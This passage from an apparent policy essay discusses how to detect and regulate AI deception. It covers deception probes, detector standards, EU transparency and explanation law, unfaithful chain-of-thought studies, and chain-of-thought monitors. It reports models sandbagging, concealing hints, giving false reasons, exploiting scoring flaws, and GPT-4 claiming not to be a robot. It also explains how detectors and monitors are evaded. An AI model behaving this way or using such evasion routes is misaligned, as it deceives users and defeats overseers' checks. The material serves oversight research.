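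Progress has been slow. DARPA launched the programme on 1 June 2026 and planned that summer to set up the forum that will choose and fund projects. It received nearly 130 responses from universities. But in October, fifteen months after the Action Plan, DARPA was still saying it would establish the forum, and its programme page listed no awards. By comparison, FAR.AI took only four months to supersede part of the UK AI Security Institute's findings on models trained to lie.

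The UK government opened the Alignment Project, a fund to support AI alignment research, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). New partners then raised the total to £27 million, and the institute named the first recipients in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant is roughly £450,000.

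The fund covers alignment research in general, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend, so only part of the £27 million relates to deception. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists interpretability and control among the fund's subjects. One clearly relevant grant pays five researchers to spend two years studying models' ability to recognise when they are being tested, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

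OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as backers. Company money makes the fund larger, but it comes from firms whose models the research may show to be deceptive, and they can decline to renew it. Research groups can't easily keep their engineers on one grant, and renewal is already in doubt. In March 2026 the institute expected to reopen applications that summer, according to its page *Our priority research areas*. By August it thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

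### Test models and records of misbehaviour

A government may get more for its money by funding test models that several groups can share. FAR.AI, for example, was able to test its probes on hidden-goal models that the UK institute's team had already built and checked. A public body could commission such models regularly. The team building each one would train it to behave in a certain way, use independent evidence to confirm that it does, and keep the behaviour secret from anyone testing a detector on it.

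The body would need to keep some models unpublished, because researchers who tune a detector on a published set tend to overfit to it. It would also need to include harmless models with odd habits, since the blue team in the sandbagging game suspected every harmless model it examined. Even then, as in that game, deliberately trained behaviour may not resemble behaviour that arises by accident.

Outsiders also can't build these models on top of a company's most capable system, though the company itself can. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise at the company in which a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is a better result than in the sandbagging game, but the flaws were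 different, and Amodei doesn't say how much the teams would have found without the tools. A government could ask developers to run such exercises with outside teams and publish both the failures and the successes.

Records of real misbehaviour would be even more valuable, because they show what a detector has to find in practice. Developers hold most of these records in their logs of user requests and agent actions. They have reasons not to share them, since the logs contain private conversations and trade secrets, and a labelled list of a system's deceptive behaviour would help anyone suing its developer. Someone also has to confirm that each case really was deceptive.

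Measuring a detector's success rate precisely also requires many confirmed cases of deception. If a detector catches 24 of 30 cases, or 80%, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. If it catches 240 of 300, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. A single developer may not have 300 confirmed cases of one kind of deception, which is a reason for developers to pool them.

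A government could send the detector to the developer, which would run it on its own logs and return only the totals. Keeping the logs with the developer protects users' privacy, but the developer could choose logs that make it look good, so an independent auditor would have to draw the sample and check some of the labels.

### A standard for detectors

A performance standard would let a regulator compare detectors without relying on the figures each seller chooses to report. The most important figure is the false positive rate on ordinary use, measured with a threshold fixed before anyone sees the test cases. Sellers should state whether that rate is per step, per conversation or per model, since false alarms add up over an agent's many steps.

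The standard should then require reporting the share of deceptive cases caught at that threshold, separately for each kind of deception and each setting. An average would hide gaps like the one FAR.AI found between a model's denials to business customers and its denials to free users.

Testers should separately measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar behaviour. They would withhold a whole category, such as sandbagging, from the detector's training data, then measure how much of that category it caught. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised the style of one set of lies could pass. Testers should also run the same method on a network with random weights. Probes can find statistically impressive patterns even there, so a method that "finds" deception in such a network is detecting something else.

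Whether these figures are good enough depends on the use. A company that processes a million conversations a day and can review 500 flags a day needs a false positive rate below about 0.05%. An auditor who spends a month examining one model can tolerate many more false alarms because there is time to follow them up. A single pass mark would suit one of these users badly, so it seems better to standardise how testers measure and report, and leave the required level to each rule that refers to the standard.

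The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has done something similar for face recognition. Companies submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have not seen, then publishes how many true matches each product misses at a fixed rate of false matches. Deception is harder to test because researchers still disagree about which statements are lies, whereas NIST knows whose face is in each photograph. The Action Plan asks NIST and CAISI to develop guidelines and measurement methods for evaluating AI, so this work would fall within their remit. DARPA's list of 15 problems includes a related one, developing common measures of resistance to attack that are credible enough to support certification.

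However, CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that it works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute has more experience with this problem, and it found the error in the code behind Apollo's published detection rate, but it can't impose a standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can write standards with more legal force, but only for duties already in the EU's AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

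### Access to activations

A standard for probes would be of little use for the leading commercial models if outsiders could not test probes on them. So far, researchers have mostly had to work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hatheway writes that independent groups without a relationship with a developer are often denied full access to models and training data, though her article is an opinion piece without figures on refusals.

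Developers could send activations to researchers, but the files would be very large. A large model might have 80 layers with 8,000 activations per token in each. At two bytes per activation, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or more than a gigabyte for a 1,000-token reply. Developers may also worry that so much internal data would help a competitor copy the model.

A more practical option would be to let researchers send their probe to the developer, which could run it internally and return only the score for each token. Researchers would still need to train the probe on activations from the developer's model, perhaps on a secure computer at the company. They would also need assurance that the developer had run the probe on the model it sells, and legal protection if they published an unwelcome result.

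Governments have some leverage as funders and customers. DARPA promises university teams access to frontier-scale computing and models, but its agenda doesn't commit companies to giving access to a model's internals, and one of its interpretability problems assumes that researchers have no such access. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed research agreements between the government, AI companies and interpretability organisations. It also wants agencies to favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. A purchasing contract could require access for an independent tester, but this condition would reach only companies that want the government's business, and a buyer with urgent needs may waive it.

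### Could interpretability support a legal duty?

A law could go further and require developers to run a detector before release, or continuously while a model is in use. If the law relied on behavioural tests, a model that could detect a test could pass it by changing its behaviour. Interpretability is appealing because a model's internal processing might be harder to disguise than its answers.

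Amodei makes the strongest case for better detection tools. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist: the answer may be informative, but it is obviously unreliable. He proposes instead an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a tendency to lie, among other faults. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem through training, and scan again.

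Amodei's optimism is based on rapid progress. Researchers once found that most individual neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. They then learned to find combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, called features, and identified over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. More recently they have traced circuits, the chains by which one feature activates another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

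Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to share this view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who see the weaknesses of behavioural tests have been too forgiving of the weaknesses of interpretability. The tools for finding features make errors and miss things. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't easily tell how much they have understood. A model may have many messy, half-learned mechanisms as well as tidy ones.

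Nanda's most important point for a legal duty is that it is very hard to prove a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but an auditor who finds none may have missed it. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features are at most about 3% of them. A reader of Nanda's post suggested that once researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model they address.

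Nanda would still use interpretability, but combine it with other methods, such as questioning many copies of a model separately and comparing their answers. A second method helps only if it catches lies that the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 20% of lies and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of lies will get past both. Internal evidence could be especially useful in commercial models. According to another comment on Nanda's post, companies put far more effort into polishing a chatbot's words than researchers do with their test models, so its words may be a worse guide to what it is doing.

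Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Nanda at first framed his post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to find deception, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. They also have different levels of reliability in mind. Anthropic's goal was to detect "most" problems, while Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is discussing systems much more intelligent than people. Both could be right, because a tool that finds most problems would be very useful to an auditor but still too weak to certify that a model is safe.

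Amodei wrote that mandatory scans made no sense at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. That would work only if the leading companies slowed down, and competition gives each of them a reason not to.

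By 2026 both positions had moved a little towards practical use. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still counted interpretability among the main defences against misbehaving models, alongside better training, monitoring and transparency laws. Nanda's team had narrowed its aims. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to reverse-engineering models, after more than a decade of such research in the field. That December, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his group now preferred tasks on which it could measure success with existing models. In an earlier interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he had said he was "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective,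 and that he no longer expected interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

This shift makes a limited duty more plausible. Lawmakers wouldn't have to wait for a full explanation of how a model works if a probe had known error rates under a good standard. The FAR.AI results suggest that such a probe may be possible for some kinds of deception. But people who didn't build the probe also have to find its flags convincing. A company facing a blocked release would contest the flag, and a researcher who commented on Nanda's post doubted that internal evidence alone would convince anyone that a model was deceptive.

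### Training to pass the test

A legal duty could also make the detector worse. If a developer trains a model on a score that includes the detector's result, the model may stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving in a way the detector misses. Both changes improve the score equally, so the detector reports fewer problems whether or not there are fewer. Park and colleagues feared a similar effect, in which training against consistency checks would produce more consistent liars.

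This can happen even if the developer never trains on the detector directly. Suppose a detector misses 20% of deceptive models, and a company makes a new version each time its model fails. If every version is deceptive and the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions passes, and the company may then believe it has fixed the problem.

A regulator could forbid developers from using the official detector in training, limit the number of attempts to pass it, and require them to report failed ones. It could also keep a second detector secret and replace it regularly, in line with DARPA's call for tests that stay ahead of the systems they examine. But outside researchers can't look for mistakes in a secret detector, and a company can't properly challenge its result. The secrecy also doesn't last, because developers learn something about what passes from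 each result.

The polygraph is a useful precedent. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a test whose accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.90. A threshold that caught eight spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people, while one strict enough to flag only 39 innocent people would miss eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening, and warned that people might learn to beat it. AI detectors have one advantage, because researchers can run a model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a suspected spy. Since 1988, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act has barred most private US employers from screening staff or applicants with a polygraph, though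 it exempts government employers. A private employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may test an employee whom it reasonably suspects, but it can't dismiss that person on the result alone.

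## Would requiring AI systems to explain themselves expose deception?

A law requiring AI systems to explain themselves would not need a reliable probe or access to a model's activations. Supporters usually call this transparency, but the word covers three duties: telling people that they are dealing with AI, explaining a particular decision to the person it affects, and documenting how a system works. The EU's AI Act contains all three, though an amending law changed several of their dates in July 2026. A duty to explain decisions could expose the most deception, but only if the explanation gives the real cause, and experiments suggest that a language model's explanation often doesn't.

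### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, which summarises the official guidelines, the duty also covers voice assistants, companion devices and AI agents, but not simple programs that return scripted answers. Suppliers must also put a machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

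The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Those systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

California has three comparable laws, which a federal challenge to state AI rules could still affect. SB 1001, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours. The AI Transparency Act, SB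 942, requires large providers to embed hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects them. Legislators postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. Its marking rules don't cover text, which is what chatbots mostly produce.

Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves or mark their text can expose a machine's claim to be human, such as when GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it was not a robot, but little else. A customer who knows she is talking to a chatbot still can't tell whether it has described the refund policy correctly. Marking the text doesn't help her either, since an accurate summary and an invented citation would carry the same mark.

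### Explaining a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

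A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score indicated that her credit was very good. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that the information was untrue, and asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

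The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a plausible but false explanation already fails the legal test. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, the agency also had to explain the difference.

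Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must significantly affect someone, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve the system's recommendation. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect.

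The Omnibus didn't change Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But according to the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. People refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR in the meantime, but those refused by an employee following a system's advice may have to wait.

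### Documenting how a system works

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and information that helps them interpret its output. The Omnibus postponed this duty by 16 months for listed uses such as lending, and by one year for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market when the duty takes effect will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

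| Duty | Law | Applies from | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a person is dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | The person |
| Mark synthetic content | AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Anyone with a tool that reads the mark |
| Explain a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | 25 May 2018 | The person affected, on request |
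| Explain a decision based on a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | The person affected, on request |
| Supply instructions for a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | The deployer |

Instructions can't reveal a particular lie, but they could warn a bank that the reasons a system gives are unreliable. The provider would first have to check whether those reasons are reliable, and Article 13 doesn't specifically require it to do so.

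### The ban on deceptive techniques

The AI Act also bans some deception outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to influence people. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the objective or effect must be to materially distort behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* says that all the conditions must be met at once. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

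These conditions suit a company that builds a chatbot to trick elderly customers out of their savings, but they are a poor fit for deception that a model learns in training. Suppose a model has learned to tell users that it has checked a document when it hasn't, because reviewers rewarded confident answers. The ban doesn't require intent to cause harm, since distorting behaviour in effect is enough, but the developer could still argue that nobody used the technique "purposefully". A regulator would then have to show that the false assurance led people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that serious harm was likely. Serious harm might be hard to show if a million users each lost ten minutes, because the total loss would be large but no single user would have suffered much.

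The ban is much narrower than Park and colleagues' definition of deception. Its extra conditions keep it from covering every flattering chatbot, which seems sensible given the heavy fines, but they also exclude much of the deception that researchers have measured. For example, a model that hides an ability from its testers is usually not yet on the market, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before release.

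### Does an explanation give the real cause?

A faithful explanation states the factors that produced the output. For a simple credit formula, a bank can calculate how much each factor contributed to the score. A language model has no comparable list of reasons to draw on. When someone asks why it gave an answer, it generates more text, and training has rewarded text that sounds reasonable.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

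In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and grading code that revealed the expected answer. If the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

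In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. The rate was 79.4% for information described as stolen, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the variation.

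These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the standard for an admission was looser. The standard can make a large difference. When Young used a second method, which mostly counted any mention of the hint, the admission rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many models evidently mentioned the professor without saying that the opinion had decided their answer. A law requiring companies to report how faithful their systems' explanations are would have to specify how to measure faithfulness.

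Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is what a customer would normally see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they know, but this goes further than the evidence, since the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention a hint. The gap matters for a right to explanation because an organisation that passes on only the final answer may leave out the part that mentions the real cause.

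All of these experiments checked explanations that models wrote before or while answering, but a person exercising a legal right to an explanation would ask afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting a thought into the reasoning of three models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a statement that the model hated humans and so had to leave out Einstein. The models named the expected item, such as Einstein, in over 99% of lists when no thought was inserted. Inserting one lowered that share by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason supplied.

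The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. They typically gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting a more diverse list. When the inserted reason was mild, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Some of these figures may be too low, because they seem to include runs in which the model ignored the inserted thought and named Einstein anyway. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for the hateful reason would still be below 7%.

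The inserted thoughts were artificial, and a model might be more open about reasoning it had produced itself. It is also unclear whether the false explanations were lies. A model may be unable to reliably tell what caused its answer, much as people sometimes invent reasons for their own choices. Hao and colleagues report that activation patterns associated with deception and flattery were strong while the models gave false reasons, but such patterns are hard to interpret without well-labelled examples of lying. Whether or not the model is lying, the person who asked receives a false reason that sounds acceptable.

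### A refused loan

Lending is a useful case because the law gives applicants a right to an explanation and researchers have tested models on loan decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single characteristic, looking for characteristics that changed the models' decisions but rarely appeared in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants who belonged to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than others. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

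Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal style, the larger one by 4.4 percentage points. Suppose a bank uses a model with this preference. Maria applies in casual language, and the model recommends refusing her. Its stated reason is that her debt repayments, at 38% of her income, are too high. The bank follows the recommendation, but the model would have recommended approving the same application if it had been written in formal language.

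Under Article 50, Maria would learn that she was dealing with AI if she had applied through a chatbot, but not if she had filled in a web form that the model processed in the background. The GDPR separately requires the bank to disclose fully automated decisions. Neither notice would include the reason the bank refused her.

If Maria asked for an explanation, the bank might pass on the reason about her debts. This would not meet the Court's standard because the system actually applied a different reason, but nobody at the bank would know that. An employee who checked the file would see a ratio of 38% and probably find the explanation convincing. Maria might spend a year paying off debt, apply again in the same casual style, and be refused again.

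The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result is more promising, provided that the bank actually reruns the application with the different data. If the model still refuses Maria with a ratio of 30%, the reason it gave starts to look false. If the bank only asks the model what it would have done, it gets another explanation that may be no more reliable than the first. Even a rerun would not identify the real cause unless somebody thought to change the style of the application.

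The instructions that Article 13 requires would go to the bank, not to Maria. They might report that the model predicts defaults accurately. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide a preference that changes about 44 decisions in every 1,000, so the instructions would mention it only if the provider had tested for it. The ban on deceptive techniques would be even less useful. The model gave its false reason after deciding against her, so a regulator would have to show that the reason itself had led her to make a seriously harmful decision, such as giving up a strong appeal.

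An auditor could find the problem by submitting many applications in both styles and comparing the results, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This method doesn't rely on the model's explanations, and it works on closed commercial models. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a particular bias without mentioning it, their method detected 85% of the hidden biases. It can detect only biases involving characteristics that a person or another model has identified for testing. It also can't determine whether a preference is unfair, since some unmentioned factors may be legitimate. But a bank that already has the model and a supply of old applications could run the test fairly easily.

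### Checking the records

Defenders of a right to explanation can reply that even a false explanation is useful, because it commits the organisation to a claim that others can check. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. CK's case supports this view. The agency described her credit as very good while the phone company was refusing her, so she had grounds to doubt the agency's account.

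Maria's explanation could produce a similar contradiction. If the bank said it refused her because of a 38% ratio but approved people with higher ratios and otherwise similar finances, the stated reason is incomplete or false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used contradictions of this kind to find unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Its tests gave models pairs of yes-or-no questions that logically required opposite answers. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and changed its reasoning to support each answer.

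This is a good reason to keep the right, but it has two limits. The first is that a reason can be consistent with the model's decisions without being faithful to how the model made them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes a criticism that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other, rather than how the model works inside. If the applicants who wrote casually also tended to have high debts, the false reason would match most of the bank's records. The second is that Maria can see only her own file, and the contradiction appears only when her file is compared with other people's. A data protection authority could make the comparison, because it can demand all the information it needs for its work. It would need the original applications, the decisions, the reasons given and the version of the model that the bank used, because a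 later version might decide differently. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the Omnibus postponed that duty too.

Companies object that such scrutiny would expose their trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument against CK, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

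The Court of Justice ruled that a general exclusion like Austria's was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores. The authority or court can therefore check the company's formula without revealing it to competitors.

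This solution works better for a credit formula than for a language model. If a judge received the formula and CK's data, an expert could recalculate her score. A language model's parameters don't state the reason for Maria's refusal, so even a judge who received all of them would need someone to run the model on altered versions of her application. The authority would also have to act faster than the courts did for CK. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice didn't explain what the agency had to tell her until February 2025, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

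## Should developers have to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Someone investigating why a bank's model refused Maria would probably learn more from the reasoning the model wrote before deciding than from the explanation it gave her afterwards. Developers also use a second model, called a chain-of-thought monitor, to read an agent's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that they can block an action or ask a person to review it. This depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can follow, and the laws on explanation don't require developers to keep the reasoning readable.

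### Why models write out long reasoning

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for the current token and earlier ones, but not what the layers above it computed. To use a higher layer's result in a lower layer, the model has to write it out as a token, which it reads on its next pass.

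Suppose a puzzle takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps before it produces a token, so it has to write down intermediate results at least three times before it can answer. The chain of thought serves as its working memory, like the paper a person uses for long multiplication.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text when a task is hard enough. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere signed the paper, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's work, would probably take planning hard enough to require written reasoning.

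The argument shows that the text must exist, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, though Korbak and colleagues don't think current models do, because models first learn to write by imitating people. A model might also write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest in its activations. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, and later models may stop doing so.

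Current training methods help too. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep bad intentions out of it. Researchers have seen models write "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in the system that scored them.

Overseers can use a model's written reasoning even if it isn't fully faithful. The experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought often leaves out something that influenced the answer. But if an agent writes that it is transferring money because a website told it to, the bank knows enough to stop the payment, even if the agent left out other influences.

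### Opaque serial depth

A developer can weaken this argument by changing the model's architecture, the way its parts connect. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring the effect by opaque serial depth, which is roughly the amount of sequential computation a model can do before it has to produce something readable.

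The simplest version is to count layers. A standard 60-layer model runs 60 layers in sequence between tokens. If the model loops through the same stack four times before choosing each token, it runs 240, enough to solve the 200-step puzzle in a single pass without writing anything down. Other designs can run many more steps in sequence. The table shows how many for a 60-layer model, counting each layer, or each handover from one token to the next, as one step.

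| Design | Longest run of steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 |
| Loops through its layers four times per token | 240 |
| Passes activations from each token to the next, over 10,000 tokens | About 10,000 |
| Feeds its activations back in as 1,000 unreadable "thoughts" before answering | About 60,000 |
| Stores unreadable memories from one task to another | No fixed limit |

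Counting layers is a crude measure because some layers perform more computation than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead break the network down into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since a circuit can add both pairs at once and then add the results. They mark the points that people can read, such as tokens, and look for the longest path between them. Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from a circuit they can build.

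For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, the bound is:

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

Here T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662 steps, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. In a design that passes activations from token to token, doubling a long text would nearly double the depth. This difference matters particularly for planning because, under widely believed conjectures in computer science, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems however much they compute in parallel.

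All of these figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether an overseer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training gave the model a reason to write like a person. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out in full the version that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, built around natural language. In an earlier version of that paper, Redwood Research points out that a developer can work out the depth from the planned design before training begins. A regulator could therefore ask for the figure before the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

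Depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows, and the model may never use most of it. A low depth is therefore good evidence against long hidden reasoning, but when the depth is high, there is reason to test the model itself for it.

### How researchers test a monitor

Researchers at OpenAI built the most extensive set of tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French, a monitor that can't read French will get no information from its reasoning.

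Their 13 evaluations all need a way of knowing what the model did without relying on its chain of thought. In one kind, the researchers change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, they might ask a model for financial advice after giving it a user's stored details, with and without the user's gender. If the advice differs, the monitor should find the reason in the chain of thought. Another kind uses mathematics and physics problems that experts can solve in only a few ways, so a correct answer shows that the model almost certainly used one of them. A third uses situations where the outcome shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated.

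For most of these tests, the score multiplies two rates:

score = share of target cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

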